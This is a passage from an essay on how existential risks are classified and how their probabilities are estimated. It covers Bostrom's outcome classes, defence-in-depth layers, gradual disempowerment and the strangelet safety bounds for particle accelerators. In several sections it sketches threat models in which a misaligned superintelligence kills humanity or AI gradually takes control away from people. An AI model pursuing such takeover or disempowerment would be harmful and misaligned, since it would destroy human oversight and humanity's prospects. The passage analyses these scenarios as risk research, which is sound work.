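| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Unrecovered collapse, plateauing, recurrent collapse |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed | Unconsummated realisation, ephemeral realisation |
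| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them | None |

In a plateau, one of the subclasses of stagnation, progress levels off far below maturity, perhaps somewhat above where it is today. A realisation is unconsummated if humanity develops mature technology but never puts it to good use. Bostrom's example is a rich civilisation of machines that have no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys the wealth. An ephemeral realisation starts well but cannot last, for instance because conflict between rival factions is bound to destroy it. Bostrom saw little practical need to worry about subsequent ruination, since all that people can do about it today is help humanity reach maturity in good condition.

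The new classes are easier to apply because they follow from a series of yes-or-no questions. These ask, in order, whether humanity avoids extinction before maturity, whether it then reaches maturity, whether it arrives in good shape, and whether its prospects last. The answers place each possible history in at most one class.

Replacing "posthumanity" with "technological maturity" also separates what a civilisation can do from what its members are like, since "posthumanity" suggested both. A reader who dislikes the idea of redesigning human beings could reject the 2002 classes for that reason, but people might reach technological maturity without changing their biology.

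The new term still doesn't make the scheme neutral. Arepo's contented, Earth-bound civilisation would count as a plateau if its technology stopped developing far short of maturity. Bostrom argues that this would be a loss because mature technology would let people create far more of whatever is valuable from the same resources, and would give them access to vastly more resources.

### One cause, several outcomes

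Sorting by outcome can put one cause in several classes. Bostrom listed flawed superintelligence among the bangs, where it wipes out humanity, and among the shrieks, where it takes over and carries out its faulty goals. Its most famous form, a machine that kills everyone and turns the solar system into a calculator, could go in either class because it does both.

The 2013 classes don't fully solve this, because intelligent life from Earth could include the machine. If every human died and the machine went on to build a technologically mature but worthless civilisation, the result would be classed as a flawed realisation, although most people would call it extinction.

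The same physics disaster can also fall into different classes. Some physicists have speculated that a particle accelerator might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, creating a bubble of destruction that would expand at the speed of light. This would be a bang if our own experiments caused it. If aliens caused it after our descendants had spread across many galaxies, Bostrom would call it a whimper, because the destruction would take so long.

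This is acceptable for estimating the size of the loss but less helpful for organising prevention, because the same research might stop a superintelligence both from killing everyone and from building a worthless future.

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, sorts risks by cause instead. It has separate parts for risks from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts. This arrangement suits a book in which specialists write about the hazards they know, and it keeps the material on asteroids in one place.

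Categories based on cause overlap too. The volume puts pandemics under unintended consequences, although many diseases come from nature and someone could release one on purpose. It puts nuclear war under hostile acts, although a false alarm could start one. Sorting by cause also makes it easy to miss what different hazards have in common.

### How disasters spread

To find features that the scenarios share, *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues 2024, first published in 2018) describes each one by which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people do not prevent or limit it. An asteroid impact, for example, might be catastrophic because the loss of sunlight ruins the food supply, the dust that blocks the light spreads through the air, and nobody has the technology to deflect the asteroid.

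A critical system is one whose disruption, beyond some limit, could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. These systems range from basic physical conditions and the human body to ecosystems, health care and food production. Failures can spread through air and water, through human networks such as airports and the internet, or through things that copy themselves, such as viruses and computer worms. A modern pandemic spreads in several of these ways.

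The reasons for failing to stop a disaster can lie with individuals, institutions or relations between states. Avin and colleagues use the Fukushima nuclear accident as a smaller-scale example. The Japanese authorities that supervised the nuclear industry also had to promote it, which weakened their incentive to be strict.

Three of the eight scenarios in the paper's table, asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war, share a mechanism, since each could block sunlight and cause mass starvation. A way of producing food without sunlight would help against all three, and might deserve more attention than it would get from someone studying asteroids alone. Avin and colleagues add that probability, cost and effectiveness matter too. They also hope that unfamiliar combinations of systems and spread mechanisms will lead researchers to dangers nobody has thought of.

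Their table leaves out failures of prevention because including them would split each scenario into many. For example, a pandemic that starts because a country neglected to monitor animal diseases calls for different policies from one that starts with a laboratory leak. More fundamentally, the scheme concerns events that kill a large part of the population, so it has no obvious place for a permanent dictatorship that keeps everyone healthy and well fed.

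### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, start from the fact that people usually stop harmful processes before they get very far. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. If c, g and e are the chances that a danger gets past each layer, given that it has passed the ones before, the probability of extinction is

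p = c × g × e

With made-up chances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05 of getting past each layer in turn, p, the chance of getting past all three, is 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. The worst dangers are those with a real chance of getting past all three. Every scenario therefore belongs to three classes, one for each layer.

For prevention, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask how many people take part in causing the harm and what they know about it.

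| | Nobody foresees the harm | People foresee it but don't intend it | People intend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people | Unseen risk | Accident risk | Malicious risk |
| Many people | Latent risk | Commons risk | Conflict risk |

Natural risks form a separate class because they can happen without human action. Burning fossil fuels was a latent risk while nobody understood its effect on the climate. It became more like a commons risk once people knew about the damage but failed to cooperate to stop it.

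The classes for response differ in how the damage grows. An asteroid impact is a "large" risk because its effects are global almost at once. Leverage risks grow in a few big steps, as when a handful of people can launch a nuclear arsenal. Cascading risks, such as epidemics, grow in many small steps, so early detection is especially useful.

The last set of classes describes how a disaster kills the remaining survivors. It may be everywhere at once (ubiquity), people may carry it (vector), or someone may hunt the survivors down (agency). It may also ruin the environment they depend on (habitat) or destroy an ability they need in the long run (capability). A terrorist attack with an engineered virus would be classed as malicious, cascading and vector. Isolated communities might survive it, which is an argument for well-stocked refuges.

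Because origins depend on what people know, a scenario can change class without any change in the physical danger. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify an AI that unexpectedly becomes powerful and kills humanity as unseen, since they knew of no learning algorithm that could behave this way. Once the developers of such a system foresee the danger, it becomes an accident risk.

The scheme covers only extinction, but it accounts for harms that would never cause extinction on their own. For example, a regional war can damage the international cooperation on which every layer depends. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare this with the deadliest accident in aviation, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights there, and the resulting congestion prevented the planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

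### Hazards and weaknesses

A civilisation might also collapse without any spectacular blow. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, which first appeared in 2018, argue that researchers have concentrated too much on dramatic hazards and neglected the weaknesses that make a society easy to destroy. They use an equation based on disaster studies:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

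The hazard is the external danger, vulnerability is the weakness in society that lets it do fatal damage, and exposure is the contact between them. An earthquake is a hazard, weak buildings are a vulnerability, and putting those buildings in an earthquake zone creates exposure. The equation has no units and is not meant for calculation, but it shows that a modest hazard may be enough to do fatal damage if the other factors are large, and that the risk can fall even if nobody can reduce the hazard. For a few extreme hazards, such as the collapse of empty space, vulnerability and exposure hardly matter.

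Liu and colleagues divide vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some come with being human, such as our constant need for food, water and air. Others result from inaction, like the lack of an asteroid defence, or from careless action, like building centralised electricity grids that a solar flare could knock out. People also keep some vulnerabilities on purpose.

Liu and colleagues divide exposure in the same way. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions of dollars rebuilding New Orleans, although it knew that the site would remain unsafe. They use the case to show that people often have reasons, such as home and history, for accepting a danger they could avoid, and they do not blame the residents for returning.

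This approach gives lawyers and political scientists much more to do, since many weaknesses lie in institutions. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) likewise examines traits that different kinds of hazard can share, such as the capacity to overwhelm emergency services and erode trust. However, the approach leaves the subject without clear limits. Liu and colleagues list urban growth, overfishing and inequality as contributors to existential risk, and almost any social problem would seem to qualify. Some of their classifications are also odd. They put misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with human interests, among the vulnerabilities that people maintain deliberately, though developers would normally regard misalignment as a failure.

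### A false alarm in every scheme

Suppose a faulty early-warning system reports incoming missiles, and a nuclear power launches its own. The war fills the upper atmosphere with soot, harvests fail for years, and the last survivors starve.

| Scheme | Where the war falls | Where an analyst might look for remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, 2002 | Bang | Anything that would let some people survive |
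| Outcome, 2013 | Human extinction | The same |
| Cause, 2008 | Hostile acts | Relations between nuclear powers |
| Avin and colleagues | The food system fails for lack of sunlight, soot spreads through the air, and checks on the warning fail | Food that grows without sunlight, better checks |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Accident, leverage, habitat | Warning systems, launch procedures, food reserves |
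| Liu and colleagues | A technical fault meets a policy of launching on warning and an arsenal large enough to cause a nuclear winter | Slower launch rules, smaller arsenals |

The war falls into the same outcome class whether it begins by mistake or by design. Sorting by cause is misleading here, since nobody meant to start a war. The last three schemes show separate points where someone could have stopped the chain of events.

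Liu and colleagues also explain why governments may not want to make the most obvious repair. They cite the theorist Kenneth Boulding, who argued that nuclear weapons with no chance of going off would deter nobody. A state that relies on deterrence may therefore accept some risk of an accident to be ready to fire. That makes launch-on-warning an intentional vulnerability that better engineering alone will not remove.

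Different paths to extinction call for different remedies. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe another nuclear war, which grows out of a conventional one. Some people survive, but civilisation never recovers, and the survivors later die in a disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided. The conflict leads to extinction through lost capability, and a more reliable warning system would not have prevented it.

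### Harms that build up slowly

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that most writing about AI assumes a sudden catastrophe, typically one caused by a superintelligence. She calls this the decisive hypothesis. Under her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover.

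Her argument relies on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a whole affect one another. A disturbance in one part spreads to the parts connected to it. It grows if failures overload neighbouring parts or if their effects feed back and make the original problem worse. Beyond some threshold, the whole system can change abruptly, as a glass shatters under increasing pressure. Feedback can also restore stability, as when a shortage of prey limits the number of predators.

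Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate almost impossible, governments keep their citizens under constant surveillance, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

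The story shows how problems that researchers usually file under ethics or social policy could make an existential catastrophe more likely. It is less convincing that the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is evidence that a crisis can reach everywhere, but the world recovered from it. The trigger in her story is also not small, since an attack that blacked out three continents would be a disaster in any society.

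Risks from sources other than AI can also accumulate, and Kasirzadeh compares accumulation in AI with greenhouse gas emissions and the build-up of nuclear weapons. An analyst could class a nuclear war set off by a false alarm as decisive by starting with the alarm, or as accumulative by starting with the decades of weapons-building that made the alarm so dangerous.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow route to catastrophe that needs no triggering event. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed human work. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. People can buy what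 they want mainly because they are paid to work.

People could lose income and political influence to automation without any AI plotting a takeover. If AI does their work better and more cheaply, most of the money now spent on wages stops going to workers. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to those that don't. A state that raises its revenue by taxing AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies that gain from automation can then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

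Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative disempowerment could look like prosperity for a long time, so the usual economic statistics might not reveal it.

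The 2013 classes can accommodate where this ends. If people die out before technological maturity and leave no intelligent successors, it is extinction, and if a mature machine economy produces little of value, it is a flawed realisation. The difficulty is with definitions that require an event. Suppose society makes a hundred unforeseen decisions to hand over control, each of which reduces the expected value of the future by 3 per cent. No single decision comes close to removing a "large fraction" of that value, yet what remains at the end is

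0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5 per cent of the original. An analyst who checks each decision separately will never find the catastrophe. Treating the whole process as one event solves the problem, but somebody has to think of doing so.

Later classifications have begun to include such cases. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes AI risks by features such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether one system or many cause it. It classes gradual loss of control separately, as an unintentional process that involves many agents and does not follow a single line of cause and effect.

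Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, doubts that society would drift into disaster in this way. He objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. consider only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the conflict and organised opposition that new technologies tend to provoke. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when depositors empty a sound bank because they believe it will fail. Fear of AI could therefore cause an upheaval long before the technology had displaced everyone.

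The criticism is fair to Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which public resistance to surveillance mainly leads governments to impose more of it, but less fair to Kulveit and colleagues. They ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and answer that economic competition would gradually weaken this opposition. Neither side has shown how strong the opposition would be. Kasirzadeh calls for models that researchers can check against historical data and controlled experiments, partly to learn when stabilising feedback is no longer enough.

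## Estimating the probability of a single hazard

After sorting the scenarios, the analyst estimates how likely each one is. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes two approaches. The indirect method uses general facts about the world to constrain the estimate of total risk. In the direct method, the analyst lists the ways humanity could fail, gives each a probability, and subtracts the sum from one to get the chance of success.

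### Combining the risks

The subtraction gives the right answer only if the disasters are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two of them could happen in the same history. Suppose three hazards threaten humanity over the next century, with risks of 10, 5 and 5 per cent. The sum is 20 per cent, which would leave an 80 per cent chance of survival. But if the hazards are independent, the actuaries' rule that Bracewell recommended to Leslie applies, and the chances of survival multiply:

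0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.812

The combined risk is therefore 18.8 per cent. The simple sum is too high because it double-counts the histories in which more than one disaster would have struck. The difference hardly matters when the risks are small, but it grows as they become larger or more numerous.

Bostrom's method of summing the probabilities of separate hazards works if each probability is defined as the chance that the hazard is the first to wipe out humanity. Humanity can die out only once, so these chances do not overlap. They are awkward to estimate separately, however, because a specialist in engineered viruses would have to allow for the possibility that a nuclear war had already killed everyone. Anyone who collects figures from several specialists needs to check which kind of probability each of them estimated.

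Independence is also an assumption. If the two smaller disasters could happen only in histories where the largest one also happened, the combined risk in the example would be 10 per cent. Hazards can also make each other worse. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) notes that a world badly damaged by nuclear war might be unable to divert an asteroid. Separate estimates that each assume an undamaged civilisation would miss this route to extinction.

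Even a single hazard involves at least two probabilities, the chance that the event happens and the chance that it is severe enough to be an existential catastrophe. Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, emphasises this in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. To estimate the existential risk from nuclear war, for example, researchers need to study what would happen to the survivors as well as how likely the war is.

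### Asteroids

The direct method works best for asteroid impacts. Astronomers need to know how many asteroids of a given size pass near the Earth and how likely each is to hit it in a given year.

For the second number, *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) simulated the orbits of five million such objects. Three of them hit the Earth, which works out at 4 × 10⁻⁹ per object per year, or 4 in a billion. The study put the number of near-Earth objects wider than 140 metres at 22,800, so the yearly chance of an impact is

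4 × 10⁻⁹ × 22,800 ≈ 9.1 × 10⁻⁵

or about one impact every 11,000 years. With only three hits, luck affects the result. Two would have given 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ and four 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. Still, the answer is close to one that the astronomer Ernst Öpik published in 1958, when astronomers knew of far fewer objects. That agreement suggests that the early discoveries were a fair sample of what was out there.

Bostrom thought an asteroid would have to be more than a kilometre wide to cause extinction, and probably 3 to 10 kilometres. Asteroids are hard to count by size because telescopes record brightness, and a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of the near-Earth population, therefore combines brightness with infrared measurements of how much light asteroids reflect. It gives 1.51 to 1.74 impacts per million years for asteroids wider than a kilometre, or one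 every 570,000 to 660,000 years. For those wider than 5 kilometres, it gives roughly one impact every 30 million years, a rate near the top of an earlier range of 16 to 32 per billion years.

These are long-run averages, and sky surveys have made it possible to do better for the near future. At the average rate, the chance of an impact by a kilometre-wide asteroid in any given century is about 1 in 6,000. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, astronomers have now identified the paths of 95 per cent of these asteroids. If none of those will hit in the next hundred years, only the missing 5 per cent can do so, and if they are as dangerous as the rest, the risk is

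0.05 × 1/6,000 = 1/120,000

This matches the figure for the coming century that ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes from *The Precipice*. The surveys cut the subjective probability of an impact to a twentieth of what it was, without changing the path of any asteroid. If they had found an asteroid on a collision course, the probability would have risen close to one.

Smaller near-Earth objects are harder to find. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* bases its total on an estimate that surveys have found about 46 per cent of those wider than 140 metres. NASA designed the NEO Surveyor space telescope to look for more of them. In simulations reported in *The Sensitivity of NEO Surveyor to Low-Perihelion Asteroids* (2024), the telescope detected over 90 per cent of objects a few hundred metres wide within five years, but only a small share of those around 50 metres wide.

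Impacts are the best-understood hazard, but astronomers know the probability of an impact far better than the probability that it would cause extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Ord considers extinction likely but not certain after an impact by a 10-kilometre object, while other researchers expect some populations to survive.

Other hazards have shorter records, and an absence of disasters can then be misleading. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, give the example of an asteroid impact with a true probability of 0.4 per cent a year. The chance of seeing none in a century of records is 0.996¹⁰⁰, or 67 per cent, so an analyst who counted only hits would probably conclude there was no risk. Counting near misses as well gives a better estimate. Observation selection effects are a further problem, because nobody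 can observe a past catastrophe that would have prevented their own existence.

### Accelerators

Some hazards have no historical record. In July 1999 *Scientific American* published a letter raising the possibility that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) could create a black hole. RHIC, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, was built to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In a published reply, the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed the black hole idea but brought up another, the strangelet, and called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article by Eric Johnson, recounts that press interest surged and that within weeks the laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a safety report.

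A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks in ordinary nuclei. A positively charged strangelet would surround itself with electrons and do no harm, but a negatively charged one would attract nuclei and absorb them. If it were stable, it might keep growing until it had consumed the Earth.

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and two other physicists, relied mainly on theory. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) to last long enough, and the collider to produce one with a negative charge. The physicists considered each of these conditions unlikely. Strangelets are cold and dense, while the collisions are extremely hot, so producing one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. A model that they regarded as very generous put the chance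 of producing a typical dangerous strangelet at 2 × 10⁻³⁵ over the life of the machine.

They also used evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding with matter for billions of years. If N similar collisions have occurred naturally without a disaster, the chance of disaster per collision is probably no higher than about 1/N. An experiment with n collisions then has a risk of at most about n/N. Another feared accident was the collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had estimated that there had been about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions whose effects would have reached us by now. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the bound on the risk is 2 × 10¹¹ / 10⁴⁷, or 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

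The risk from strangelets is harder to bound this way. The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays strike its surface directly, and its survival is evidence that such collisions are safe. But most strangelets made there would be moving fast and would break up when they hit other nuclei, so Jaffe and colleagues counted only one lunar collision in a million. The result also depends on which cosmic-ray collisions are considered similar to those at RHIC.

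| Lunar collisions taken as comparable | Number over the Moon's life | Number after allowing for break-up | Upper bound on the risk from RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gold on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 |

The last row comes closest to the real experiment, but its upper bound of 1 places no limit on the probability. Jaffe and colleagues took the first row most seriously because theory suggested that strangelets would form more easily at lower energies. They conceded that no purely empirical limit was fully satisfactory under worst-case assumptions.

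Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, used a natural process that resembles the collider more closely: collisions between cosmic rays in space. Like the two beams at RHIC, cosmic rays can meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge slowly enough to survive. Slow strangelets would drift in the gas between the stars, end up inside new stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Because astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, Dar and colleagues concluded that the chance of producing a dangerous strangelet is below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. At RHIC's 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the risk is below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years.

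This argument also has a gap. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that a strangelet might last long enough to start consuming the Earth but decay long before the gas around it formed a star. The bound also doesn't carry over to more powerful machines. Dar and colleagues calculated a safety margin about 50,000 times smaller for ALICE, an experiment then planned for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Assuming the same number of collisions, that would weaken the ten-year bound to about 1 in 1,000, and they advised finding better limits.

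### Kent's criticism of the bounds

In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), the physicist Adrian Kent described several ways in which the cosmic-ray bounds could fail, without challenging the theoretical arguments. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he asked whether the bounds would be reassuring even if they were correct.

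A bound is only an upper limit, and the actual risk may be lower. If the theory is right, the risk from strangelets is exactly zero, and the Moon's survival is consistent with that. But Kent argued that someone who relies on the bound alone has to ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound allows. With a world population of 6 billion, a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ means 120 expected deaths, and the 10⁻⁵ in the table above means 60,000. Kent doubted that anyone would have authorised the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro De Rújula told *New Scientist* that multiplying the bound by the world's population was "absurd".

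Dar and colleagues had also written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this did not follow. At a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, the expected number of disasters over that time is one, and the chance of at least one is 63 per cent.

The first version of the Brookhaven report made a similar mistake by describing bounds of 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁵ as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, Jaffe and colleagues removed the phrase, tightened the bounds tenfold and said they would not try to decide what level of risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the government had authorised the experiment partly because of the first version, which was still on the laboratory's website in 2003.

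In a note added in 2015, Kent suggested how expert physicists could have gone wrong. On their most cautious assumptions, a near-certain disaster at RHIC would imply about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving them all would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero. Its survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster. But a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster implies only about one dangerous strangelet in the Moon's history. The Moon would have a 37 per cent chance (e⁻¹) of surviving that, so its survival is hardly evidence against a risk of that size.

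Kent compared the bounds with British policy on nuclear waste, which rejected any yearly risk above one in a million of killing a handful of people. Scaled up to everyone on Earth, this limit would require a yearly risk of extinction well below about 10⁻¹⁵. Some people involved in the collider decisions preferred an "asteroid test", under which a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, roughly 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger does not justify imposing an avoidable one, and that asteroid impacts may be avoidable anyway. Dar and colleagues' main bound did not guarantee that the collider would pass even this easier test.

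Kent argued convincingly that the bounds were not enough by themselves, but his argument does not settle whether the theory was enough, as Jaffe and colleagues believed. Kent also accepted that the benefits of research might justify a small risk, but noted that RHIC's defenders had called the risk negligible instead of making that case.

A risk estimate can look scientific even when no known calculation supports it. In a 1959 interview about the first atomic test, Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Kent could find no calculation that gave such a figure. When Kent asked Hans Bethe about it through an intermediary, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and said it was far too large.

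### Allowing for a flawed argument

A calculation that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion assumes that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows if it might be wrong. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. P(X|A) means the probability of X given that A is true. Either the argument is sound or it isn't, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways, and their probabilities add up:

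P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to each term gives

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and disaster would still be very unlikely if it were, again 1 in 1,000. Then

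P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from cases where the argument is mistaken, so if the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the argument would be by far the most likely explanation.

A flawed argument is generally as likely to overstate a risk as to understate it. But an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so correcting nearly any error large enough to matter raises it. For risks that are already large, the correction is trivial and might turn 10 per cent into 10.001 per cent.

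Ord and colleagues looked at several kinds of evidence on how often scientific arguments are flawed. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000, but one statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though lives depend on the calculations. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

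None of these figures measures how often physicists' safety reports are wrong, and a rounding error rarely overturns a conclusion. But papers can also contain errors that nobody notices or that do not lead to a retraction. Together, the figures make it hard to defend a chance of error as low as one in a million for a long, untested argument.

Ord and colleagues separate three places where an argument can fail:

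P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

The theory is the general science, the model applies it to the case, and the calculation produces numbers from the model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was an error of theory, since nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet from within.

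In the accelerator debate, Dar and colleagues' argument takes about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument has a 0.3 per cent chance of containing at least one. The risk from such errors would then stay below the paper's yearly bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ only if the chance of disaster given an error were less than about 1 in 1.5 million.

RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the case for its safety, which had not accounted for the fact that people could only ever observe that their own planet had survived. Their corrected bound on the probability of catastrophe was less than 10⁻¹² a year, which still supported the original reviewers' conclusion, but the reviewers had missed the problem. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory also undermined the assumptions that Wilczek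 had used to rule out black holes at existing accelerators. Even Kent's paper overstated one of the Brookhaven bounds by a factor of two, and the mistake stood for twelve years until Johnson queried the figure.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. That may be a fair account of what the physics implies. But treating it as the overall probability would require near-perfect confidence that the physics is correct, or that any theory replacing it would also imply there is no danger.

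### What the formula cannot supply

The formula requires a value for P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails, but the argument doesn't provide one. The result depends heavily on the value chosen, as the following figures show. They keep the other numbers from the one-in-a-billion example.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
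| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| Zero | 1 in a billion |

When Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, they assumed for illustration that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed. The experiment would then be acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flaw was below 0.15 per cent. They thought it would be too bold to assume so low a chance without a substantial argument. A physicist could fairly reply that a mistake in a proof of safety does not create a danger. Jaffe and colleagues had similarly argued that loopholes in the cosmic-ray bounds would not make strangelets any easier to produce. This is a reason to choose a low probability of disaster given a flaw, but it does not determine a specific figure.

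The asteroid estimate is much less vulnerable to this problem. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that astronomers had badly misjudged the surveys, the risk in that case would presumably be the long-run average of about 1 in 6,000 per century. This adds 0.001 × 1/6,000, or about 1 in 6 million, to a risk of 1 in 120,000, an increase of only 2 per cent. Analysts can use the record of impacts to estimate the risk roughly if the more precise argument fails, but they have no such fallback for accelerators.

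Further arguments can reduce the uncertainty if they do not share the same weaknesses. In a 2008 study, Mangano and Steven Giddings defended the safety of the Large Hadron Collider in three stages. They argued that tiny black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep their electric charge, and those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and done their damage long ago. If they did neither, they would either grow too slowly to threaten the Earth or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each stage had a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the failures were independent, all three would fail only once in a million cases. But the failures are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same mistaken physics could affect more than one stage.

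Ord and colleagues also considered whether their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. They answered that when there is no plausible way for the pencil to cause a catastrophe, refusing to drop it is just as likely to end the world as dropping it, so the two risks cancel out. They also applied the formula to their own paper. Even if there were only a 10 per cent chance that they were right to raise an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, the combined estimate would be 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the original figure.

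### The quality of published estimates

Most hazards fall between asteroids and accelerators because there is some relevant data on them but no record of the catastrophe itself. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard and rated the methods behind them. Their ratings for five of the ten methods follow.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
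|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |

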